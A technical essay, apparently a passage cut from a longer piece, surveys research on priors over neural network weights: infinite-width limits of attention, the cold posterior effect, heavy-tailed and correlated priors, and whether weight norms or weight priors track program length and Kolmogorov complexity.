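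Suppose a head gives a share p of its attention to one position and 1 − p to another, and the value entries are independent with variance 1. Each output entry then has variance p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.82 for a 90–10 split. Because p varies between draws of the weights, the output follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which isn't Gaussian. Hron and colleagues proved that the output becomes Gaussian if the number of heads also grows without limit. In their simulations with a width of 1,000, the output was clearly non-Gaussian with one head and close to Gaussian with 100.

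In *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) say that real transformers have between 1 and 128 heads, and they derive the infinite-width limit for a fixed number of heads. In this limit, the attention scores are Gaussian, and the output is Gaussian for any given set of scores.

A transformer's function prior is not a Gaussian process, even when the transformer is very wide. The shape of the weight distribution still shouldn't matter, because the attention scores are also sums over many weights, and other distributions with the same variance should produce the same mixture. Both papers assume Gaussian weights, so neither proves this, but Sakai and colleagues cite proofs that non-Gaussian and weakly correlated weights lead to the same limits in other architectures.

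### What the limit leaves out

These theorems compare priors on events of ordinary probability. Scherlis and Belrose put the prior probability of even a small trained language model at about 2 to the power of minus 1.2 billion, so a guarantee that two probabilities differ by at most 0.01 is useless for good language models. Two priors could produce indistinguishable samples and still assign good language models log-probabilities that differ by millions of bits.

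Such a difference could arise for unusually large weights, for example. The table compares the code length of a single weight under Gaussian and Laplace priors with the same variance, at any fixed fine precision.

| Size of the weight, in standard deviations | Extra bits under the Gaussian |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 52.6 |

If good weights follow a Gaussian, the Gaussian prior saves only 0.08 bits per weight on average. One weight in 650 lying ten standard deviations from the mean would cancel that advantage. The two priors over functions may differ less than these figures suggest, since a network can often avoid one large weight by splitting a unit's computation across several units.

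Celli notes that infinitely wide fully connected networks with Gaussian weights can't learn features, meaning internal representations adapted to the data. Trained transformers do learn features, so their success may depend on how finite networks differ from the infinite-width limit. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) describes these differences as interaction terms added to the Gaussian prior over functions. The shape of the weight distribution can affect these terms, but its influence shrinks with width. For example, a sum of n Laplace weights of equal importance has an excess kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails, of 3/n.

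When weights have infinite variance, a few of them dominate at any width. Among 1,000 draws from a Gaussian, the largest typically supplies about 1% of the sum of squares. Among 1,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails and infinite variance, the largest supplies more than half on average. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, proved that deep networks with such weights converge to a heavy-tailed process instead of a Gaussian one. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) cites Neal's finding that individual heavy-tailed weights can represent "hidden features" even in the infinite-width limit, while the contribution of each Gaussian weight vanishes.

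### The cold posterior effect

If the standard Gaussian is a good prior, its posterior should predict well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it often didn't. They sampled networks from the posterior, averaged their predictions, and repeated the exercise with altered posteriors of the form

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T),

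where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and making the Gaussian's variance ten times smaller. As T approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain, and these are what textbook training with weight decay looks for.

In theory, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average if the prior and the assumed noise are right. This held when Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the prior. On the CIFAR10 photographs, however, a 20-layer image network predicted much better once T fell below 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 was better than T = 1. This improvement at lower temperatures is called the cold posterior effect. Sampling more networks wouldn't have closed the gap, because extrapolating to infinitely many at T = 1 gives a loss of 0.341 nats per photograph, still worse than at lower temperatures.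 A network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative also predicted best at low temperatures, between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. A typical network drawn from the prior assigned most photographs to the same few classes, much as an untrained transformer favours certain tokens. But in both cases, typical draws don't show how much probability the prior puts near good predictors. Stronger evidence is that larger networks needed lower temperatures, and that no prior variance between 0.001 and 10 removed the effect.

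### Labels and altered images

The assumed noise model could also be wrong. Laurence Aitchison pointed out that people who build image datasets tend to discard ambiguous pictures. Suppose they keep a picture only if three labellers agree, and a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each labeller. All three then choose it with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. A learner that uses 0.8 as the likelihood counts only a third of the evidence, which cubing the probability would correct. By the same logic, a temperature of 0.01 would require 100 labellers. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that such curation can explain only part of the effect.

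Data augmentation is another possible explanation. Developers often train image networks on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture. The copies add information, but the usual formula still counts each picture once, so a lower temperature might compensate. When Pavel Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code without augmentation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, the effect disappeared.

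Izmailov and colleagues also sampled the posterior far more accurately, with a method that comes arbitrarily close to the true posterior if run long enough. Their CIFAR10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. With a Gaussian prior and T = 1, the averaged predictions beat those of a normally trained network and of an ensemble of 50 such networks. On film reviews, T = 1 was more accurate than any other temperature they tried. Wenzel and colleagues got a different result on film reviews, but they didn't use augmentation there, so augmentation can't explain the disagreement. The two teams used different samplers, and Izmailov's prior had a variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so either difference could be responsible.

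The shape of the prior made little difference in these near-exact posteriors. Accuracy on the reviews was 86.6% with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails.

The same posteriors did badly on corrupted photographs, and at high levels of corruption even a single trained network beat them. This is probably because the posterior, unlike weight decay, leaves weights random where the training data don't constrain them. For example, if a corner pixel is always black in training, the weights attached to it stay random, and noise in that pixel at test time will disturb the prediction. A Laplace prior of similar width would have the same problem.

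Several causes may be at work at once. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, reproduced the effect with curation, data augmentation and the prior each acting alone, so its presence doesn't identify the cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning the ordinary posterior follows the training data too loosely. This could result from a prior that gives too little probability to good functions or from a noise model that sets the rate of wrong labels too high.

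*Priors Matter* (2025) tested reinforcement learning without curated labels or flipped pictures. It found that lower temperatures clearly improved the performance of programs that learn simple games by estimating the future reward of each action. The prior is a plausible cause, although the programs' assumptions about noise could also be wrong.

### Heavy tails and correlations in trained weights

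Fortuin and colleagues looked for better priors by examining networks they had trained without a weight penalty. In fully connected networks, the trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were closer to a Laplace distribution. In a 20-layer image network, the early layers had heavy tails and the later ones were nearly Gaussian. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the weights for neighbouring pixels within a filter tended to be similar.

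The researchers then built these patterns into priors. In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors predicted better than the Gaussian at T = 1 and removed or reversed the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors mostly did worse than the Gaussian, but a Gaussian prior with correlations between neighbouring weights did better. In the 20-layer network, this correlated prior helped most at low temperatures, so it slightly strengthened the cold posterior effect. Fortuin and colleagues don't expect any one prior to be best for all architectures and tasks.

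Choosing one of four fixed distributions as the prior after seeing the trained weights adds at most 2 bits to the description length, which is far too little to account for a real improvement.

The correlated prior is still Gaussian. It changes how the weights relate to one another but not the shape of each weight's distribution. Unlike shape, correlations can still have an effect in the infinite-width limit. Fortuin and colleagues cite work finding that infinitely wide convolutional networks lose the benefit of using the same filter everywhere if their weights are independent, but not if the weights are correlated. So if the standard prior for transformers has a serious flaw, independence is at least as likely to be the cause as the Gaussian shape.

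In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors under seven practical approximations to the posterior, using three image datasets and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. For any given approximation, accuracy was almost the same under all four priors. The choice of approximation mattered much more. The cold posterior effect was strong in methods that fit a separate Gaussian to each weight, and weak in methods that train several networks while pushing them apart. The effect appeared without data augmentation, so augmentation can't be its only cause.

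Cheng and colleagues warn against concluding that priors are unimportant, because their approximations may be insensitive to the prior. With a handful of trained networks, one can find weights with high posterior density but can't measure the volume around those weights. The heavy-tailed priors made a difference in the earlier study, which used a sampler that explores the posterior more fully.

### Bayesian transformers

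There is less evidence on transformers. *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers* (Cinquin, Horn and colleagues, 2021) tested several approximations to the posterior over all the weights, and none improved on ordinary training. An approximation with a separate Gaussian for each weight had an accuracy of 10.1% on handwritten digits, about the same as guessing, compared with 97.9% for ordinary training. Another approximation, which places a Gaussian around the trained weights, reached 97.2%, so the low accuracy seems to come more from the approximation than from the prior.

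Cinquin and colleagues partly blame the prior for the method's poor results. When they replaced the standard Gaussian with priors that better matched trained transformers, results improved on nearly every task. In the digit test with the lowest accuracy, the log-likelihood improved by 27%, which would lower the loss from 3.18 nats to about 2.32. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so the method would still do no better than that. In tests that labelled words by part of speech, the gains were at most about 2%. No single distribution fitted the trained weights on all the datasets.

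They also object that networks drawn from the standard prior are often too confident, while networks drawn from their improved priors give nearly equal probabilities to all ten digits. This is a weak reason to prefer the improved priors, because good predictors of handwritten digits are confident, and averaging over many confident networks that disagree still gives uncertain predictions before training.

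*Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (2025) avoids the choice of shape by starting with a prior that reproduces a trained transformer's behaviour, then updating the weights on new data. Such a prior does contain information about the world, but that information comes from earlier training, which usually began with Gaussian weights.

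## Do small weights mean short programs?

A Gaussian centred on zero gives its highest density to small weights, and weight decay pulls trained weights towards zero. Whether this preference is sensible depends on which functions a network can compute with small weights. If small weights are enough for functions that have short programs, but functions with long programs need larger weights or more of them, then preferring small weights also means preferring short programs.

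Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a result of this kind for an idealised transformer. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is close to

δ² × K / log₂ K,

where δ is the size of the smallest non-zero weight that the network can store. The ratio of the two quantities approaches 1 as K grows. The sum of squares is the square of the weight norm, and it is what weight decay penalises in the textbook case.

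### The idealised transformer

Musat's transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so a longer computation doesn't need more weights. Each pass also adds a blank position to the context, which gives the network as much memory as it has time to use. One output signals when to emit a symbol, and another signals when to stop. Most language models instead pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. They do loop in one sense, because each token they generate becomes part of the next input. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped designs that can run any program.

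The theorem also requires fixed precision, meaning that every weight is a multiple of δ and no larger than some maximum. Without this condition the result would be false, because a single weight between 0 and 1 could encode a million-bit program in its binary digits while adding less than 1 to the sum of squares. We could then infer nothing about the length of the program from the size of the weights.

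### From weights to a program

Half of the proof shows that a network with few non-zero weights can't compute a very complex function, because a list of those weights is a program for the function. Suppose the network has W non-zero weights. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero always stays at zero, so we can delete it. Each remaining neuron has at least one non-zero incoming weight, so at most W neurons remain, and naming one takes about log₂ W bits.

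For each neuron in order, the list gives the source of each incoming weight, which takes about W log₂ W bits in total. The list must also record how many weights each neuron has and how large they are. This adds at most a number of bits proportional to the sum of the squared weights in units of δ², which is small compared with W log₂ W when the network is large and its weights are as small as possible. A fixed program that can simulate any such transformer then reads the list and computes the function.

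The list and the simulator together can't be shorter than K, the length of the shortest program. W log₂ W must therefore be at least about K, so a network whose weights are all the smallest size needs at least about K / log₂ K weights. Larger weights don't help, because a weight of 3δ adds nine times as much to the sum of squares as a weight of δ but takes only a few more bits to describe.

### From a program to weights

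The other half of the proof shows that about this many weights are enough. It relies on a weight's position carrying information even if its value doesn't. In Musat's example, a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can record any ordering of 1,000 items with a single 1 in each row and column. There are 1,000 factorial possible orderings, so the positions carry about 8,500 bits, or 8.5 bits for each 1.

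Musat stores an n-bit program in a b × b block of weights inside an MLP matrix, where k of the weights equal δ and the rest are zero. There are at least (b²/k)^k ways to place the k weights. If this number is at least 2^n, every n-bit program can have its own pattern. Musat sets b to about n/(log₂ n)², and k is then close to n/log₂ n for very long programs.

The network also needs a way to read the pattern. It keeps two pointers, r for the row and c for the column, each a list of b numbers with a 1 at the current place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the block by c picks out the current column j. A hidden unit for each row i then computes

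ReLU(W_ij + δr_i − δ).

In the current row, r_i is 1, so the last two terms cancel and the unit returns the entry W_ij. In every other row, r_i is 0, and the unit returns zero because W_ij is at most δ. Summing the units gives the current entry. The column pointer moves one place on each pass, and the row pointer moves at the end of each row. This reader has about 11b non-zero weights, a share of the total that approaches zero as n grows.

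The network writes the entries into its context, decodes them into the program and runs it. It does this by simulating a Turing machine, a simple computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The context serves as the tape. Attention fetches the contents of neighbouring cells, and the MLP computes the next step using a few hidden units for each combination of machine state and symbol. The head moves at most one cell at a time and the context grows by one position on every pass, so the head can't run off the end of the tape. The simulator is the same size for every program, so it too becomes a negligible part of the total for long programs.

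### A program of a million bits

For K = 1,000,000, log₂ K is about 19.9, so the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, each carrying about 20 bits.

This is only the leading term, and the construction needs many more weights. With Musat's choice of b, the block has 2,518 rows and columns and about 375,000 non-zero weights, and the reader adds about 28,000. A larger block of 4,000 rows and columns would reduce the total to about 160,000, still three times the formula's figure before counting the simulator.

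Most of the reader's weights also have size 1 instead of δ. If δ is 0.01, the stored program in the smaller block adds only about 38 to the sum of squares, while the reader adds about 22,700. A better reader might add less, but the formula could still be far off for any program of realistic length. The theorem also ignores running time, as Kolmogorov complexity does, but the network would need 6.3 million passes just to read the smaller block.

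### Weight decay as compression

Suppose we describe a dataset by giving a function, then the data encoded using that function. The total length is K plus the function's log loss on the data in bits. A learner that minimised this total would find the best single explanation of the data by the standard of the universal prior, but it would miss the benefit of averaging over several explanations.

Weight decay of strength λ minimises the log loss plus λ times the sum of squared weights. The smallest possible sum is about δ²K / log₂ K, so the smallest penalty is about K when λ is log₂ K / δ². Musat uses this to prove a theorem about compression. Let C be the shortest possible total length. If λ is close to log₂ C / δ², the function that minimises the penalised loss has a total length whose ratio to C approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex.

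Nobody knows C in advance, but a rough estimate is enough because only its logarithm matters. If C is a trillion bits, log₂ C is 39.9. An estimate ten times too high would give 43.2 and make λ about 8% too large.

The required λ corresponds to a very narrow Gaussian. By the usual link between weight decay and Gaussian priors, its standard deviation is δ/√(2 ln C), or about δ/7.4 when C is a trillion bits. Even the smallest non-zero weight is then 7.4 standard deviations from zero, which makes it a trillion times less probable than a weight of exactly zero. It therefore takes about 40 more bits to encode than a zero, which is roughly the number of bits needed to state its position in a very large network.

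Training starts from a very different Gaussian. OLMo 2's starting weights are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is more than a hundred times the gap between neighbouring numbers of that size in common 16-bit formats, so hardly any of them are exactly zero. The theorem is also about the single best setting of the weights, while nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies far from its peak. Musat's results for randomly drawn weights are partly negative. So the theorem gives a reason to use weight decay of a certain strength, but doesn't show that the usual starting distribution is a good prior.

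The list-of-weights argument also gives a guarantee much like the PAC-Bayes bound. If a network fits all its training examples, then with high probability its error rate on new ones is at most about the length of its weight list in bits divided by the number of training examples, no matter how many zero weights it has. With a list of a million bits and 100 million examples, the limit is about 1%, ignoring lower-order terms.

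### Small weights with many digits

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) points out that small weights can be very informative, so neither the sum of squares nor the sum of absolute values is a good substitute for description length.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters. They used small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, and six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For each language, they started from a network that already predicted the next symbol perfectly. A search procedure then randomly changed networks and kept those with the lowest sum of training loss and a penalty.

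One penalty was the sum of the squared weights. Another was the number of bits needed to describe the network, with every weight written as a fraction. A weight of 0.1 needs few bits because it is 1/10, while 0.02234 needs more, despite being smaller, because it is 1,117/50,000. The table gives each network's description length and how far its loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

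| Language | Starting network | After search with description-length penalty | After search with sum-of-squares penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets of two kinds | 579 bits | 327 bits, 2.0% above | 2,248 bits, 21.3% above |
| Nested addition formulas | 967 bits | 431 bits, 0.4% below | 1,200 bits, 1.4% above |
| A tiny fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0% above | 1,330 bits, 21.0% above |

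(Test loss can fall slightly below the optimum because the test set is finite.) With the sum-of-squares penalty, the networks grew and fit chance patterns in the training data, while the description-length penalty made them shorter with little or no drop in accuracy.

Much of the damage came from letting the search add new units and connections. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the existing weights to change, the sum-of-squares penalty left the networks for the three simplest languages at most 1.2% above the optimum. But when they trained networks for these languages by gradient descent from the perfect weights, the test loss still got worse with a penalty on the sum of squares or of absolute values.

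This doesn't contradict Musat's theorem, because the fractions had no fixed precision, but it raises a question about how well the theorem describes real networks. In one common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so a weight can take thousands of values while adding almost nothing to the sum of squares. Musat's leading term counts only the information in a weight's position, about 20 to 40 bits for realistic programs. A 16-bit weight's value can hold nearly as much information, so it isn't safe to ignore the value at these sizes.

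### Circuits instead of programs

Program length may also be the wrong measure of complexity for a transformer that doesn't loop. A short program can repeat an instruction a million times, but a network with a fixed stack of layers needs separate weights for each successive step. Circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function, counts every repetition because a circuit uses each gate only once.

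*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to the weights of networks with residual connections, which transformers also have. The weights can be any real numbers, and the circuit only has to approximate the network's output to within some error ε. The simplest version of Jacot's measure, R, is the sum of each weight's absolute value multiplied by how strongly the output responds to that weight. The rigorous proof uses a more complicated measure of the same kind.

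As in Musat's proof, one half of the argument converts the network into a shorter description. We can delete connections at random, keeping each with probability proportional to its contribution to R, and enlarge those that remain to make up for the deletions. About R²/ε² connections are then enough to keep the typical error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the original network had a million weights or a billion. A modest circuit can then do the arithmetic for the remaining connections.

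The other half turns circuits into a network. It replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. A few ReLU units can compute each of these. The network then adds up the outputs of a series of circuits, each of which corrects the error left by the ones before it.

The gap between the two halves is wider than in Musat's theorem. Minimising Jacot's measure guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If a million gates are enough, the circuit found could still have about a trillion. Jacot suspects that gaps this large occur only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps, and obtains a much tighter result for functions built from smooth pieces.

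Jacot also suggests why gradient-based training might find small circuits, even though finding them is usually an extremely hard search problem. Suppose the number of gates needed for error ε grows in proportion to ε^(−γ). Jacot proves that if γ is greater than 2, averaging functions of a given complexity produces a function at most a constant factor more complex. The set of such functions is therefore nearly convex, and convex problems have no poor local solutions where a search can get stuck. From the rate at which language models improve with more data, Jacot infers that γ is about 18 for language, which means that halving the error would multiply the number of gates by about 260,000. No one has yet proved that gradient descent reaches the smallest circuit or comes close to it.

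These results support the Gaussian only indirectly, because Jacot's measure isn't the sum of squared weights. It depends on how sensitive the output is to each weight, so a tiny weight can count for a lot, while a large weight that has no effect counts for nothing. Jacot cites earlier work showing that, in deep fully connected networks, the sum of squares instead tracks a kind of rank, roughly the smallest number of dimensions through which the function can pass its information.

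### What a prior needs in order to be universal

Another approach is to ask which priors over a transformer's weights would be as good as the universal prior. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, call a prior universal if the shortest combined description of the model and data under it is at most a constant longer than under any other prior, for every dataset.

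To achieve this, for each computable function, at least one setting of the weights must compute it and have a description length under the prior within a constant of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. By the mixture bound, a Bayesian learner then has the same guarantee as under the universal prior, up to a constant. This constant includes the description length of an interpreter that runs programs, so it may be large compared with a small dataset.

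A transformer of fixed size can't compute every function, so Shaw and colleagues study transformers with more and more layers and longer and longer contexts. They put extra tokens before the input, use the vectors of those tokens to encode a program, and set the remaining weights to interpret it. A prior that assigned probability 2 to the power −n to the weights encoding each n-bit program, and zero to all other weights, would meet the condition but waste most of what a transformer can do.

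Their more flexible prior is a mixture of Gaussians, which can have several peaks. Large groups of weights share one mixture, and training adjusts the position, width and height of its peaks along with the weights. The total description length includes the bits needed to describe the mixture. When the weights encode a program, the mixture has two very narrow peaks at −1 and +1, one for each value of a bit, so each weight that holds a program bit takes exactly one bit to describe.

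A single Gaussian is less efficient in this scheme. Suppose the network reads only a weight's sign, and the sender describes the weight as a normal distribution instead of an exact number. The description length is the KL divergence between this distribution and the prior. If the sign must be right 99.87% of the time, the shortest description takes 1.66 bits under a Gaussian prior. If it may be wrong only once in a billion times, the shortest takes 2.6 bits, so a million-bit program might take 2.6 million bits. The extra bits come from describing the weight as a normal distribution, rather than from the prior. Half of the prior's probability lies on each side of zero, so a Bayesian learner that counted every weight with the right sign would need only one bit.

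Other features of the design matter more. Shaw and colleagues removed the helpful features one after another and, each time, derived an upper bound on the cost of an n-bit program. Here S is the space the transformer has for programs and memory, and T is the number of steps it can run.

| Weights limited to a few values | Number of program tokens fitted to the program | Same weights in every layer | Limit on the cost |
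|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | n + log₂ S |
| No | Yes | Yes | Proportional to n |
| No | No | Yes | Proportional to S |
| No | No | No | Proportional to S + T |

All the limits leave out a constant. For a 1,000-bit program in a transformer with space for a million bits, the limit is about 1,020 bits in the top row and at least a million in the third. Ordinary language models resemble the bottom row, where the number of bits grows with the total number of weights.

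These are upper bounds for particular constructions, so other ways of encoding a program might give shorter codes. They also apply to codes that describe a single setting of the weights. Averaging over many settings would reduce the code length somewhat, because weights that the network never reads are like the unused bits of a padded program. Shaw and colleagues' mixture prior uses this effect to avoid encoding unused program tokens. Averaging helps less with the last row, because if every layer has separate weights and has to carry out the interpreter's next step, the code must include a new copy of the interpreter for each layer.

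### Learning PARITY by minimising description length

Shaw and colleagues tested their mixture prior on PARITY, a function that random transformers almost never compute on long strings. They trained a 42-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits and evaluated it on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They also set the weights by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The hand-set network processes one position of the string per layer and flips a running answer at each 1.

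| Starting weights | What training minimised | Cost of the model | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Total description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The prior strongly favours the right solution, which takes about 3,000 times fewer bits to describe than the one that training found from random weights. The failure therefore lies in the search, not the objective. Listing the labels takes about 100,000 bits, so the trained model's description is 28 times longer than the labels it was meant to compress. Plain gradient descent, a simpler optimiser, did even worse, with 49.6% accuracy on the longer strings.

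The experiment is small, and the hand-set network doesn't use the construction from the theory. It computes PARITY directly in its layers and ignores the extra tokens. Shaw and colleagues think this is unsurprising, since simulating a Turing machine uses a transformer inefficiently, and they use it in their proof only to establish a worst case.

The search is difficult even in shallow networks. Description length measured with fractions changes abruptly from one weight value to the next, so gradient methods can't minimise it directly. Shaw and colleagues' mixture prior gives a smooth objective, but the search still failed on a two-layer network that only had to copy four bits. Starting from random weights, training reached a total description length of 337 bits at best, compared with 99 bits for weights set by hand. The hand-set solution used a prior with several narrow peaks. During training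 from random weights, the peaks merged into one, so the learned prior looked much like a single Gaussian.

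## Does the whole prior behave like a prior over programs?

Musat's theorem about small weights and short programs concerns the single best setting of the weights. A Bayesian learner averages over every setting, so its predictions depend on the total prior probability of all the settings that compute a function. If that total were never much below 2^(−K) for a function whose shortest program has K bits, a Gaussian prior over weights would have nearly the same guarantee as the universal prior for the functions a transformer can compute.

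### Free bits

The argument for this starts from the padded programs described earlier. With padding, a K-bit program has probability 2^(−K) however long the codes are, because the machine ignores the bits after the program ends.

Short programs are more probable only because of the free bits after the program's end. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, contrast this with a uniform distribution over valid programs up to a maximum length, say 1,000 bits, with nothing after the program's end. Each program then has exactly one code, so a 100-bit program is no more probable than a 1,000-bit one. Even when free bits are allowed, they help only a learner that counts how many codes agree, not one that looks for the single most probable code, because every code is equally probable.

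In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, Lucius Bushnaq suggests that weights work the same way. If a function needs only some of a network's weights, the rest act as padding. Each further detail a function needs fixes more of the weights, which makes the function exponentially less probable. The analogy requires a network that can act at least roughly like a universal computer with limited time and memory, using its weights as the program. Bushnaq warns that this is an oversimplified story from a talk, and he later tried to turn it into mathematics.

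### A bound that survives a change in the data

The result was the bound described earlier, which extends the mixture bound to real-valued weights. In symbols, Bushnaq proves for a uniform prior, N yes-or-no labels and any reference network w* that

learner's loss ≤ loss of w* + Nε + C(w*, ε).

Here C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the prior probability of the set of weights whose outputs match those of w* to within ε on every possible input.

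The proof starts with the probability that the learner gives the observed labels, which is an average, over all weight settings, of the probability each setting gives them. Dropping every setting outside the tolerated set can only lower this average. Each network inside the set gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* does, so it gives all N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times the probability under w*, and taking negative logarithms gives the bound.

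The best tolerance ε depends on the amount of data. Suppose C grows like λ log₂(1/ε) as ε shrinks, the way volumes do in singular learning theory. Bushnaq leaves open whether C does this. The sum of the last two terms of the bound is then smallest when ε = λ/(N ln 2). With λ = 100 and a million labels, ε is about 0.00014 bits and the two terms total about 1,420 bits. Ten times as much data would raise this total by only about 330 bits.

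The proof doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so their source can change partway through. In singular learning theory, the error is an average over the training distribution. If the training data are photographs of animals outdoors, a network that matches w* on those photographs counts as equally good even if it fails on animals indoors. Bushnaq's set excludes such a network because every member of the set must match w* on every input. This makes the set smaller and C larger. Leaving out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can undo some of this increase. Nobody knows how much larger C typically is for real networks. The reference network must also predict well both indoors and outdoors, or its loss will make the bound useless.

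### Exchanging networks for programs

Bushnaq's bound holds for any parameterized family of functions, including polynomials, so it isn't enough by itself to show that C is small for functions with short programs.

Bushnaq proves a matching bound for a learner that averages over all programs of a fixed length, run with limited time and memory. The learner's loss exceeds that of any program in the set by at most the length of that program's shortest version. Switching to a different universal computer adds a fixed number of bits and requires somewhat more time and memory. Bushnaq also states two conjectures, one for each direction, about whether converting between programs and network weights requires comparable increases.

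The conjecture about replacing networks with programs is that, for any network w*, the program learner's loss is at most the sum of the loss of w*, Nε, C(w*, ε), and the length of a program that describes the architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a program can simulate any network to a chosen precision. Without limits on time and memory, the conjecture follows from the mixture bound. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes Bayesian learning over a fixed set of models as one of the samplers that make up the universal prior. This sampler draws weights from their prior and then generates data from the resulting model. The loss of Solomonoff's learner therefore exceeds the network learner's by at most the length of the sampler's program. But averaging over all the weights takes far more time than any realistic limit allows, so the version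 with limits needs its own proof.

The conjecture about replacing programs with networks is the one that would justify a prior over weights. If it were true, the network learner's loss would be at most the sum of any given program's loss, that program's length, and a term for making the network simulate the computer that runs it, up to the chosen precision. If both conjectures were true, switching from programs to networks would be much like switching from one programming language to another. Bushnaq thinks the conjecture about replacing programs with networks is false for networks in general, because a uniform prior over the coefficients of polynomials is unlikely to resemble one over programs. It might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal computer with limited time and memory, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back.

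Being able to simulate a computer may not be enough, though. *Proof idea*, Bushnaq's sketch from earlier in 2025, went from the claim that transformers are equivalent to such a computer to the claim that Bayesian learning on them is a form of Solomonoff induction. A commenter objected to that step. Over a countable set of hypotheses, the usual bound on a Bayesian learner's loss holds for any prior, and the bound depends on program length only if someone chooses the prior 2^(−K). Over continuous weights, the prior affects only terms that don't grow with the amount of data. Treating weights as code therefore doesn't automatically connect a function's probability to its program length.

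The commenter accepted such a connection in one setting, where the learner's hypotheses are noisy versions of Turing machine codes. Changing a code's unused bits doesn't affect the learner's error, so the learning coefficient has an upper bound that depends on the code's length. To extend this to transformers, someone would have to show that changing their unused weights doesn't affect the error either.

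### Silent neurons

Bushnaq tried to prove the conjecture for transformers that write out intermediate steps, and found it harder than expected. A natural design stores the program in the MLPs, with one ReLU unit for each bit and a mechanism for looking bits up. If the program doesn't fill the available space, some units are left over. A spare unit doesn't affect the output if its bias is negative enough to keep it from ever firing, and its outgoing weights can then take any values. But its incoming weights must stay small enough not to overcome the bias.

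We can calculate how many bits it takes to keep a single unit silent. Suppose the unit has one input between −1 and 1, and its incoming weight w and bias b are uniform between −1 and 1. It never fires if b is at most −|w|, which has probability 1/4, so keeping it silent takes 2 bits. (The probability is also 1/4 if w and b are standard normal.) With ten such inputs, b must lie below minus the sum of the ten weights' absolute values, which has a probability of about one in 80 million, so silence takes 26 bits. Setting an outgoing weight close to zero also makes the unit harmless, but keeping that weight within 0.001 of zero takes 10 bits.

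In Bushnaq's attempts, the shortfall appeared as a factor greater than one multiplying the program's length. For a program of length K, a factor of 2 would turn a probability of 2^(−K) into 2^(−2K). This might not matter much with a lot of data. For a program of a billion bits and OLMo 2's four trillion training tokens, the allowed excess loss would rise from about 0.00025 to 0.0005 bits per token. But unlike the penalty for changing programming languages, this penalty would grow with the program's length.

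A crude design could do worse than that. Suppose a network has room for a million program bits and the program takes up 1,000. Even at 2 bits per spare unit, silencing the rest takes about two million bits. The lost probability goes to networks whose spare units interfere with the program. Shaw and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their least flexible priors, for which the upper limit on the number of bits needed grows with the space available instead of with the program's length.

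Bushnaq sees two ways around the obstacle. The weights could store the program inefficiently, as long as every leftover bit is free, or every bit of every weight outside the simulator could hold a bit of the program. Bushnaq thinks the second may be even harder to achieve. The weights have other kinds of freedom, but Bushnaq considers the known ones insufficient. Bushnaq hadn't attempted a proof for recurrent networks.

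### From programs to circuits

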